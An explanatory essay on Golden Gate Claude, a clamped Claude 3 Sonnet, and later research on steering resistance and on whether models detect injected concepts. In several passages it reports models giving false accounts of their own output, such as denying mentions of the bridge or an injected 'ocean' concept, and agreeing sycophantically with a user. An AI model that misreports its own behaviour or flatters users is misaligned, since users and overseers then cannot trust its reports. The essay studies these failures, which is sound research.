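Users chose which conversations to share, and this especially affects the self-reports. A model that insists it never mentioned the bridge is funnier than one that calmly says its answers seem skewed, so the surviving examples probably contain more absurd denials than the average conversation did. Rice's transcript suffers less from this because it preserves a long exchange and not just the best line. But Rice chose to post it, and "round 1" in the title suggests that there may have been other rounds. The transcript shows that the model could be wrong about text in plain view, but not how often its self-reports were false.

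Rice's wording was also leading. "Why are you obsessed?" assumes an obsession, and "you lose!" invites the model to concede. The model might have answered differently if Rice had asked a neutral question, such as whether it had noticed anything unusual about its replies.

A larger gap is the lack of a control conversation. Claude 3 Sonnet without the clamp might also have denied an accusation of obsession, or mentioned a forbidden word while explaining that it would avoid it. Testing this would have required asking the ordinary model the same questions. Rice's questions make sense only after replies full of bridges, so the tester would also have had to insert the altered model's replies into the conversation as if the ordinary model had written them. If the ordinary model then produced the same denials, the clamp would explain why the altered model kept mentioning the bridge, but not why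 it described its own behaviour falsely.

Later researchers have run similar controls on open models. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied replies in which a steered model breaks off, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and starts again. They found no such restarts in 7,892 trials without steering, so they could attribute the restarts in steered replies to the steering, at least on the 38 explanatory questions they used. No comparable figure exists for anything Golden Gate Claude said about itself.

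It is also unclear how much the model could read about its own situation. In Rice's copy, every reply but the last is followed by a notice that Golden Gate Claude is an experimental model demonstrating a technique from interpretability research, and that users should not expect "reasonable" responses. The same notice appears under Willison's pretzel recipe. Since the wording is identical under such different replies, the website probably added the notice, and it may have shown it only to users. In that case, the model had no written clue to the cause. If the notice was part of the model's input, the model had a fairly good explanation available every time Rice asked why, and never used it. Its failure to do so is only weak evidence that it could not see the notice, because it also overlooked the name of the bridge in its own greeting.

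## When did it notice, and what were its apologies responding to?

Golden Gate Claude seems to have acknowledged its obsession only after it had written about the bridge. In the one long conversation that survives, it did so only after the user objected. This timing suggests that the model was responding to the text of the conversation, though the clamp itself could have had some influence on the apologies. Later experiments on an open model come closer to separating these two influences, and they suggest that the model notices mostly by reading the conversation.

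Below, saying that the model "noticed" means that it wrote something that correctly described its own answers as off topic. The word does not imply that the model had an experience of noticing.

### Anthropic's later judgement

When Anthropic announced the demo in May 2024, it warned users about unexpected answers but did not discuss whether the model would notice them. Seventeen months later, Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) described experiments in which newer Claude models sometimes reported a concept that researchers had added to their activations. In contrast, Anthropic wrote, Golden Gate Claude did not seem to be aware of its obsession until after it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

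Anthropic gave this judgement in half a sentence, without transcripts or counts, in an article meant to show what was new in the later results. The company may have seen many more conversations than the public has, so its impression is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

The judgement concerns when the model seemed unaware, and it doesn't imply that repeated mentions were enough to make the model notice. In Issa Rice's conversation, the model named the bridge in each of its first three replies, but when Rice asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it answered that it didn't.

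The paper behind the article, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), explains why the timing matters. It counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if the state influenced the description internally, and not through words the model had already written, a condition it calls internality. As an example of what this excludes, Lindsey describes a model that is steered to obsess over a concept and recognises the obsession after a few sentences. Such recognition can be useful in practice, but anyone could do the same by reading the transcript.

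### Reading, agreement or detection

When the model writes that it keeps mentioning the bridge, it may be accurately describing its earlier replies, which it can read in its input. It may also be agreeing with a user who has just said so, as chatbots often do. The third possibility, and the only one that would be introspection, is that something in its later layers detected the abnormally strong bridge signal and made the admission more likely.

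The explanations lead to different predictions. If the model notices the problem by reading the conversation, it should sometimes admit it when nobody has complained, but only after the first out-of-place bridge. An ordinary model given the same conversation should make the same admission. If the model is merely agreeing with the user, it should admit to things it hasn't done whenever a user insists that it has. If it detects the clamp, it could report something odd before it has written anything about bridges.

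The explanations can also both be true. An accusation may direct the model to a passage it would otherwise have missed, so the admission depends on both the user and the text.

### What came before each admission

In the conversation posted by riceissa, the user brought up the model's mentions of the bridge or the city six times. The user asked why it was obsessed, why it kept mentioning the bridge, and why it mentioned San Francisco, and the model answered each question with a denial. The other three times, the user stated that the model had lost the game or had just mentioned the bridge again, and the model admitted it.

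This pattern is what one would expect if the user's wording strongly influenced the answer. A "why" question leaves room to dispute the premise, while the natural reply to "you lose again" is to agree. The order of the messages doesn't explain the pattern, because the third denial came between the first and second admissions.

The second round of the game is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The model first denied having mentioned San Francisco, then admitted it after Rice declared the round lost and explained that even saying it wasn't in the city broke the rules. The model's earlier sentence had not changed in between, and as far as anyone knows, neither had the clamp. The difference was that Rice had now asserted the fact and clarified the rule. The clarification may have mattered, since the model could have been disputing what counted as a mention. But it had also written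 that it had not referred to the city at all, which was wrong under any rule.

The phrase "You're absolutely right" is another sign that the model was partly just agreeing with the user. It appears at or near the start of four replies. Two are true admissions, and one restates the rules. In the fourth, the model told Rice he was right, then contradicted what he had just implied by denying that it kept mentioning the bridge. Because the phrase introduced a false denial as well as true admissions, it is poor evidence that the model had checked anything.

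The admissions had little effect on what followed. After each of the first two, the model named the bridge in its next reply. After the third, it relapsed within the same reply and praised the bridge's beauty.

The closest it came to commenting on the problem without an accusation was during the first round, when it said it would try to answer without mentioning "the massive bridge this time". The conversation was enough to explain the words "this time", which suggest some record of earlier failures, because Rice had already complained about the bridge and then set the rule only a few messages before the remark.

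In all six messages, Rice was right that the model had mentioned the bridge or the city. A false accusation, for instance that the model kept bringing up the Eiffel Tower, would have been more informative. If the model had apologised for that too, agreement with the user would better explain its other apologies. Nobody seems to have saved such a test from the 24 hours when it was possible.

### A model that condemned its own output

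In the paper that preceded the demo, Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, twice the setting in their bridge example. The model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning it. It described its own output as hate speech, called itself biased and wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found the response unnerving, both for its offensive content and because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

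Agreement with a user is an unlikely explanation here, since the researchers describe no user who objected. The model's reading of its own reply explains the behaviour fairly well. The researchers remark that clamping such a feature might force the model to do something it had learned in training to resist strongly. Once a hateful sentence was in the reply, a model with that training was likely to condemn it. But the clamp was still active and would then have pushed the next sentences back towards abuse. The model could alternate in this way without any part of it registering the clamp.

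The hatred feature may even have produced some of the condemnation. The model's remarks about itself were insulting, and a feature for hatred could plausibly make it hateful about whatever it was discussing, including itself. The bridge feature similarly affected how the clamped model described itself when the researchers asked about its physical form. If the hatred feature did the same, part of what looks like remorse would be steered hatred directed at the model itself.

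Templeton and colleagues might have been able to investigate the apparent conflict using a feature they had found for internal conflicts and dilemmas. This feature was active just before the ordinary model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word as requested. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. They report no measurement of the feature during the hateful replies, so "conflict" describes how the text reads, not anything they observed inside the model.

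The case helps explain why Golden Gate Claude so often let its mistakes pass. Claude's training gave it strong reasons to condemn racist abuse wherever it appeared, but much weaker reasons to object to the mention of a landmark, even in a recipe.

### Does a steered model correct itself when nobody complains?

Because Rice objected to the model's answers, it is hard to tell whether the model apologised after reading its own words or simply agreed with Rice. McKenzie and colleagues tested a model without any user objections. They asked it a single question, steered it towards an unrelated topic while it answered, and recorded whether it broke off and started again. They call this behaviour "endogenous" steering resistance because the recovery comes from the model and not from a user.

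The researchers used 38 practical questions, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a business plan. The five models were Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each trial the researchers drew an SAE feature at random, excluding the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to that question. Where the features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half, because models have trouble recognising that an abstract push, such as one towards tactful refusal, is abnormal. They then added the feature's vector to the residual stream at every token of the reply.

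The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the first attempt, compared with about 90 for answers without steering. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts. It also split a reply into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, with words such as "wait, that's not right".

In one trial, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature about positions of the human body. Its first attempt began with standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability properly, which scored 75. The second attempt lost marks for a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends, so the steering was still affecting the text.

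Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. Its last attempt scored higher than its first in about half of these, so 3.8% of all steered replies contained a successful restart. The other four models stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The restarts can't have been agreement with a user's correction, because no user had said anything was wrong.

The 3.8% figure depends on how the researchers steered the models and counted restarts. They chose the layer for steering Llama-3.3-70B partly because restarts were clearer there, even though the SAE came from a later layer. They made a similar choice for the largest Gemma model. In a separate test that applied the same strength to every feature, restarts peaked at 2.7%, at a setting slightly below the usual one, and became rarer as the output broke down. The count also excludes replies that drifted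 back to the question without an announcement.

But the effect doesn't seem to depend on the particular grader or on SAE features. Four other language models agreed with Claude 4.5 Haiku 90–96% of the time about whether a reply contained more than one attempt. When the researchers steered with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles instead, 3.6% of 278 replies contained successful restarts. With so few replies, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 6.5%.

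The difference between models is harder to interpret. Llama-3.3-70B was the only model of its size in the study, and it also differs from the Gemma models in design and training, so the difference may not mean that larger models notice more.

### What an unsteered model does with the same text

In a plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, McKenzie and colleagues wrote that the largest model "sometimes notices the problem mid-answer". It could be detecting the steering or reading the off-topic words it had just written. To test whether the words alone were enough, they used a prefill, text that someone else places in the model's reply as if the model had written it.

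The researchers took the openings of off-topic replies that Llama-3.3-70B had produced under steering, placed each one at the start of a new reply, and let the same model continue with the steering off. The model then had the off-topic text in its context but no altered activations to detect. For comparison, they measured how often Llama restarted on the same questions with the steering on and no prefilled opening.

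| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, first 500 characters supplied | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,100 characters supplied | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 1,500 characters supplied | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Unsteered, first 2,000 characters supplied | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, nothing supplied | not given | 2–3% | about 50% |

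Turning off the steering made restarts several times more common, whereas it should have made them rarer if detecting the steering were their main cause. An off-topic opening is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to hinder both restarting and giving a better answer afterwards.

The steered rate of 2–3% is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed openings of 500 to 2,000 characters that stayed off topic, which ruled out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. They also didn't keep separate steered counts for each length, so the comparison is rough. But even 7.4% is no higher than most of the unsteered figures.

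The control does not completely rule out detection. Steering might give the model a faint signal that something is wrong while also damaging its ability to act on that signal, which could hide a small contribution from detection. But the restarts can be explained without an internal monitor, as McKenzie and colleagues accept.

The same figures help explain why Golden Gate Claude could list bridge bricks in a recipe without comment. Even without steering, Llama didn't explicitly start over in more than 86% of replies with a blatantly off-topic opening. Language models have learned to continue a text, and an odd beginning often gets an odd continuation. An ordinary model that found the same half-finished recipe in its own reply might often have completed it without comment, so Golden Gate Claude's silence doesn't show that the clamp kept it from noticing what it was writing.

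### Does reading also explain staying on topic?

Llama often stayed closer to the question after a restart, even though the steering remained on. The new text itself could explain this, because once the last few sentences are about fractions, more sentences about fractions become likely, whatever the steering adds.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B had restarted successfully. They scored three kinds of continuation for relevance, all written under steering. Continuations with no helpful text to build on scored 8.7. Those that followed an on-topic passage written without steering, the same length as Llama's own corrected passage, scored 30.4. The text Llama actually wrote after restarting scored 54.5.

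Supplying an on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own restart was associated with a rise of about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. They suggest several possible explanations for the rest. A passage that explicitly rejects the wrong topic may guide the model better than one that simply answers the question. Restarting may activate other internal processes. Or the model may use the steering as information about which topic to suppress, which would be a form of detection.

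Selection could also account for part of the gap. The researchers defined these 447 replies as ones in which the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the natural text after a restart came only from successes. The continuations from supplied passages were not filtered this way and included any failures. A fairer comparison would include the restarts that didn't help, about half of the total in the main experiment.

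So reading explains the restarts well but only partly explains the recovery afterwards. The rest of the recovery is the best evidence in this study for some internal resistance to steering, but it is weaker evidence than the factor of two makes it look.

### Which features take part in a restart?

The researchers also searched Llama-3.3-70B for features that contribute to restarts. They generated an ordinary answer to each of the 38 questions, shuffled the answers so each followed the wrong question, and looked for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26.

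Setting all 26 features to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the change had not simply made the answers better or worse. When the researchers instead zeroed random features with similar activity levels, successful restarts rose slightly, to 4.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 26 features therefore seem to contribute to restarts, although most restarts happened without them.

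Only about half of the features were more active when the answer didn't fit the question, so the researchers dropped their original name for them, "off-topic detectors". The features' automatic labels also vary, and include one for hesitation in speech and another for the acknowledgements section of academic papers. In a test on 20 new questions, zeroing either the features that were more active off topic or those that were more active on topic seemed to reduce successful restarts. But the count fell from 12 to between 7 and 9, out of about 240 replies in each version of the test, which is too few to establish much.

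During 146 successful restarts, the average activity of these features was 4.4 times as high in the off-topic part as in replies that needed no correction. It began to change before the model wrote anything like "wait". The researchers had found the features without any steering, by pairing questions with the wrong answers, so the features ought to respond to a mismatch between question and answer, whatever caused it. Such a signal is part of how a model reads, and it doesn't mean that the model has access to the cause of the mismatch, which here was the steering.

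### What happens if the model has orders to watch itself?

McKenzie and colleagues also got more restarts by adding a sentence to the question. The most effective one told the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed that it was drifting. With this instruction, the share of steered replies in which Llama-3.3-70B restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction.

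The model normally corrects itself in 7% of its replies, but with the instruction it does so in almost a third, so an inability to recognise the problem is evidently not all that holds it back. Part of the difference must be willingness, meaning only that the instruction makes the model more likely to write a restart. The researchers warn against concluding that the instruction switches on an existing monitor, because it may simply encourage phrases like "wait, that's not right". Giving the same instruction to an unsteered model and counting needless restarts would help to settle this.

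The researchers tried five other instructions, two of which named the topic of the steering. One correctly told the model that an SAE feature with a particular label was steering its output, and that it should ignore the feature. On Llama-3.3-70B every instruction improved on the baseline, but the one about watching for off-topic text worked best, ahead of the one that stated the cause. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers counted how often the model stopped, and only the off-topic instruction asked it to stop.

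The notice beneath Golden Gate Claude's replies described it as an experimental model demonstrating a research technique. Even if the model could read the notice, it was a much vaguer hint than the one Llama received, and it contained no request to check anything. Rice's rule against mentioning the bridge was closer to the effective instruction. It made the model comment on its own mentions more often but didn't help it stop for long.

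### Why the apologies changed so little

Apologizing for a mistake is different from correcting it, and McKenzie and colleagues found that training can produce one without the other. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write examples of a model going off topic, admitting it, and starting again properly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these examples and ordinary answers, using only the admission and the corrected answer as training targets so that the model would not learn to go off topic. They then readjusted the steering so that first attempts were about as poor as before.

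The more self-correction examples the training included, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model had learned to break off and announce a mistake without getting better at fixing one. The experiment tested only one training recipe, on a small model that was not steered during training, and a different recipe might do better. Steering may also limit how good any second attempt can be.

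Something similar probably happened to Golden Gate Claude. When Rice pointed out a mention of the bridge, an apology was the natural reply for a helpful chatbot, and the conversation contained all the information it needed to write one. But apologizing didn't change the clamp. The bridge feature stayed at its fixed value, and any promise in the text had to compete with it at every token.

Golden Gate Claude may also have had a harder task than Llama. McKenzie and colleagues added their vector only while the model was writing its answer, so the model read the question unaltered. Anthropic's clamp also acted on the question and all earlier messages. The 26 features are weak evidence that a model recognises it has gone off topic by comparing its answer with the question. If so, a clamp that adds the bridge to both would make the mismatch smaller. No one has tested this explanation on Claude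 3 Sonnet, but researchers could test it on Llama by steering the question as well as the answer and counting the restarts again.

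## Can newer models detect an injected concept before they mention it?

Some newer models can sometimes detect an injected concept before they mention it. In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named a concept injected into its activations in about 20% of trials, before the word had appeared in its reply. Researchers have since found similar behaviour in several open models. They disagree about how much of it is introspection and how much is a side effect of steering, which may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes".

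### Why the timing matters

Golden Gate Claude's admissions came after the bridge was already in the conversation, so the model's ability to read that text is enough to explain them. That explanation doesn't work if a model reports a concept before it appears in the text. Suppose a researcher gives a model the same prompt with and without the concept of bread added to its activations. If the model reports an injected thought only when the concept is added, and does so before any mention of bread, the change to its activations must have caused the report.

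A model could still name an injected concept without first detecting it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to write "love". The model naturally begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true, and the activations caused it, but the model recognised nothing until it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model detects an injected thought at all, because an urge to write "bread" does not obviously lead a model to answer "yes".

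### Lindsey's experiment, step by step

Concept injection is steering used as a test. To make the concept vectors, Lindsey chose 50 random words and gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by each word in turn. He recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, on the last token before the model's reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{bread}} - \text{average of } \mathbf{h} \text{ over other words}$$

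The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, such as a user asking for information. What remains should mostly represent bread, although Lindsey accepts that the vectors may carry other meanings too. To inject the concept, he added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{bread}}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The method needs no SAE, and unlike a clamp it adds the same amount at every token.

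The researcher starts the conversation by telling the model that "thoughts" can be injected into it and will be on half of the trials. After a short acknowledgement in the model's turn, the researcher announces the first trial and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins at the line break just before "Trial 1" and continues to the end of the reply, so the model's activations are unaltered while it processes the explanation.

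In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting a concept. None of the production Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 such trials, though this result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if the tested model claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, made the claim before using the word, and wrote coherently. The rule about order excludes the kind of noticing that Golden Gate Claude showed, because a model that has already used the word could have noticed the concept by reading its own reply. For example, when Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", broke off, and reported the thought.

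Opus 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials when concepts were injected at strength 2 into a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey picked this layer and strength after trying many, so 20% is a best case.

The successful replies also included claims that nobody can check. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quoted a reply in which Claude described "something that feels like an intrusive thought". Lindsey's scoring supports Claude's report that a thought was present and its naming of the concept, but he warns that the model may have confabulated the rest, including any description of how the injection felt.

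### When the injection was too weak or too strong

At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually answered that it detected nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the reply. Injecting "dust" made the model claim to perceive a faint speck of dust, and injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which didn't answer the question and made no sense coming from a language model. Stronger injections produced garbled text. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" looks much more like these high-strength failures than like anything Lindsey counted as a success.

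In some failures, the model denied detecting a concept that was obviously influencing its answer. When researchers injected "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". Golden Gate Claude similarly told Issa Rice that it had no fixation while it kept bringing up the bridge.

Opus 4.1 was also better at detecting some kinds of concepts than others. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and it missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. It reacted to random vectors with no known meaning only when they were much larger, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

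### How the test differs from the 2024 demo

Anthropic presented the speed of detection as an important difference between the new results and Golden Gate Claude, but the two cases also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Golden Gate Claude | Lindsey's best condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Change to the activations | One SAE feature, clamped | A concept vector, added |
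| Layer | Middle | About two thirds of the way through |
| Strength | Unpublished, but enough to bring the bridge into most answers | 2, chosen because detection worked best there |
| Tokens affected | All of them, including the user's questions | From just before "Trial 1" to the end of the reply |
| What the model was told | Nothing about a change, unless it could read the website's notice | That a researcher might inject a thought |
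| Question | Whatever users typed | Whether it detected an injected thought |

As far as we know, nobody asked Golden Gate Claude about its activations before it mentioned the bridge. The model didn't volunteer an early report, but the demo doesn't tell us whether it would have failed Lindsey's test.

Lindsey also ran a version closer to the demo. He told Opus 4.1 nothing about injections and asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Only two of 50 replies suggested introspection. In one, after "amphitheaters" was injected, the model described architectural spaces layered within its processing. So even the best model in the study rarely gave a useful report when the prompt didn't tell it what to look for. Lindsey tested Claude 3 Sonnet as well. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, but success among the other models did not closely follow their general ability, so the newer model is only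 one possible reason for the different outcome.

In the unprompted test, the share of replies saying that something was unusual rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but almost none of the extra replies identified the concept. The model may have detected something without being able to identify it, or the injection may just have made it more likely to say yes.

### Does steering simply make "yes" more likely?

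Lindsey tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say yes in general by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The number of yes answers did not rise. This is useful evidence against a general push toward yes, but counting answers can miss a shift too small to change them.

Before a model picks a token, it gives every token a score called a logit, and the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" sets the odds between them. Raising the "yes" logit by 3 relative to "no" multiplies the odds of a yes by about 20. A model with a 1% chance of falsely reporting an injected thought would then report one about 17% of the time, but a model with a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing that people can breathe underwater would still almost never agree. The same increase could therefore produce a result like Lindsey's on one question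 and have no noticeable effect on the other. Opus 4.1 gave no false positives in 100 control trials, but this does not rule out the explanation, because a model with a 1% chance of a false positive on each trial could easily do the same.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed measuring the logits directly. Write $L(q)$ for the gap between "yes" and "no" on question $q$, and $\Delta(q)$ for the change in that gap when the researcher injects a vector. The introspection score is then

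$$\text{score} = \Delta(\text{injection question}) - \Delta(\text{factual question})$$

where the factual question might be whether the Earth is flat. A general push towards yes cancels out, while real detection should leave a positive score.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, made this comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with 40 combinations of layer and strength. The shifts on the two kinds of question were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 logits. In this model, the push towards yes accounts for all the apparent detection.

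They then designed two tests that a bias towards answering yes cannot affect. In the first, they injected a vector into one of several sentences and asked the model for that sentence's number. In the second, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. With five sentences to choose from, guessing would be right 20% of the time. At its best setting, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was right about 88% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter version was right about 65% of the time, and the 1-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

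These peaks make the ability look more dependable than it is. With ten sentences, the largest Llama averaged 16.8% across all settings, against 10% for guessing. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) claims that tests of location can reduce some of the problems with yes-or-no questions. But these tests may have their own problem, since a large vector added to the third sentence could draw the model's attention there and make "3" a more likely answer without the model recognising an injection. Still, the results show that a model can have usable information about an injection even when its yes-or-no answers reveal none.

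Larger models seem to detect an injected concept before mentioning it better than smaller ones do, though not perfectly. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false positive, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50.

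Steering did little to push answers to blunt factual questions towards yes, so Lederman and Mahowald tried questions closer to the injection question. They asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into another model, whether the model itself now felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting, steered Qwen said yes to the question about hands in 29% of trials and to the one about the cow in 16.3%. In many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in the other model as in itself.

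But in some layers, the model said yes to the question about itself more often than to any of these control questions. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on those layers. The case is reasonable, but the raw detection rates make it look stronger than it is because the model gave so many wrong yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald also changed how they interpreted the question about another model from one version of the paper to the next, which shows how much depends on choosing the right control.

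The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication on the same Llama model. The choice of settings could explain part of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald tried strengths from 3 to 11 on Llama but reported results only for 7 to 10. They dropped strengths at which replies were too incoherent or the peak detection rate was below 25%. That is a sensible way to find an effect, but it makes the effect look more common than it would to someone who chose a strength in advance.

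### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025) described a more general worry, which they called causal bypassing, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. To show that a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. But the intervention may change the report by a route that doesn't pass through the state. The report would then be accurate and change with the intervention, even though it didn't depend on the state.

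When researchers inject "bread" into a model, it may say that it is thinking about bread only because the injection makes it write about bread. Morris and Plunkett therefore gave little weight to the model's ability to name the concept. They originally thought that detecting an injection didn't have this problem, because a vector for text in capitals is unrelated to the idea of being injected, and they saw no direct way for it to make the model write about that idea.

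A commenter named Derek then suggested that a steered model could claim to detect an injected thought because the claim leads smoothly to a word that the steering makes more likely. The model would be like a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into his next scene, in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright will have the patient say yes, because that gives him a natural way to bring in the aardvark. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that even the detection result might not avoid causal bypassing.

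Lindsey tested this explanation by changing the last line of the prompt. The new line told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so a "no" would lead to the favoured word as easily as a "yes". Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with a prompt that rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept. The models still detected injections at moderate rates without false positives. These results make it unlikely that Derek's explanation is the main one. They don't address the possibility that the injection simply makes the model more likely to answer yes, which would also be causal bypassing but wouldn't require the model to be steering the conversation.

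### What happens inside a model that detects an injection?

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism, mainly in Google's Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and traced the effects through the later layers. At strength 4, the model reported an injection in roughly 39% of trials.

Researchers found a group of features, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection. Just after the injection layer, very many other features each respond to some kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates. When the gates are weak enough, the model stops defaulting to "no" and reports a thought.

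The researchers tested this account by intervening on the gates. Returning the leading gates to their normal values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers injected nothing but gave the gates the values they would have had under injection, the model falsely reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. So the gates help cause the answer. The features that most strongly promoted "yes" had no comparable effect.

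Macar and colleagues also asked whether some concept vectors trigger detection merely because they point in a direction that makes the model more likely to say yes. They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and steered along the difference between them, both forwards and backwards. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. Detection must therefore depend on more than position along a single line, because otherwise a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger it.

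This is the best evidence that detection has a real mechanism, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about yes answers. Many of the gates are active just before or during negative answers to questions in general, so an injection that suppressed a general tendency to say no could look very much like detection. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how much the same injection weakens the gates when the question is about something else, and whether the answer also changes.

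The mechanism seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often with an injection, so its answers didn't distinguish between the two. In checkpoints from another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, training on example answers didn't produce reliable detection. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other.

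Chatbot training also seems to hide some of the ability to detect injected concepts. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations involved in refusing requests, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this habit suppresses accurate reports too. Golden Gate Claude's "as an artificial intelligence" answers could have been a similar habit, but no one has tested that on Claude 3 Sonnet.

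Training can greatly improve detection. Macar and colleagues trained a single constant vector, added to Gemma's activations, to encourage correct reports. It raised detection of 100 new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) had earlier reported that a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, once trained, could identify injected concepts it had not seen in training, such as "volcano". A trained model's success shows that the activations contain the information needed for detection, but not what the model could do before training.

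### Detecting that something is there, but not what

Lindsey's 20% figure counts only cases in which the model both detected the injected concept and named it correctly. Lederman and Mahowald argue that detection and naming have different sources. In their view, the model detects that something is unusual without identifying it, and the steering later makes the right word more likely to appear in the reply.

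Their first evidence is the models' wrong guesses. If a model had partial access to the concept, an injection of "orchids" should sometimes produce a near miss, such as "roses". Instead, Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of its 4,733 wrong identifications. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In Lindsey's experiments, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals gave false positives, most often claiming to detect "apple" and "elephant". These words look like default answers when a model is asked to name something.

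Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether detecting an injection is separate from naming the concept. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the question, it claimed detection almost as often as before, but it mentioned the injected concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later layers. The timing of the guesses also suggests that the two abilities are separate. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer. The wrong guess "apple" seems to come out early unless the steering has time to replace it.

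If they are right, correctly naming the concept is little evidence of introspection, because a clamped model would name the Golden Gate Bridge anyway. If, before the bridge had come up, Golden Gate Claude had said that something unusual was affecting its answers, that would have been better evidence than any number of mentions of the bridge.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, includes a variant of Lindsey's test on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the researchers found the direction in the activations that on average makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. They then injected such directions while the model read the question. In most trials Sonnet 4.5 reported the injected concept, and in the example shown, the word did not appear in the reply before the model reported it.

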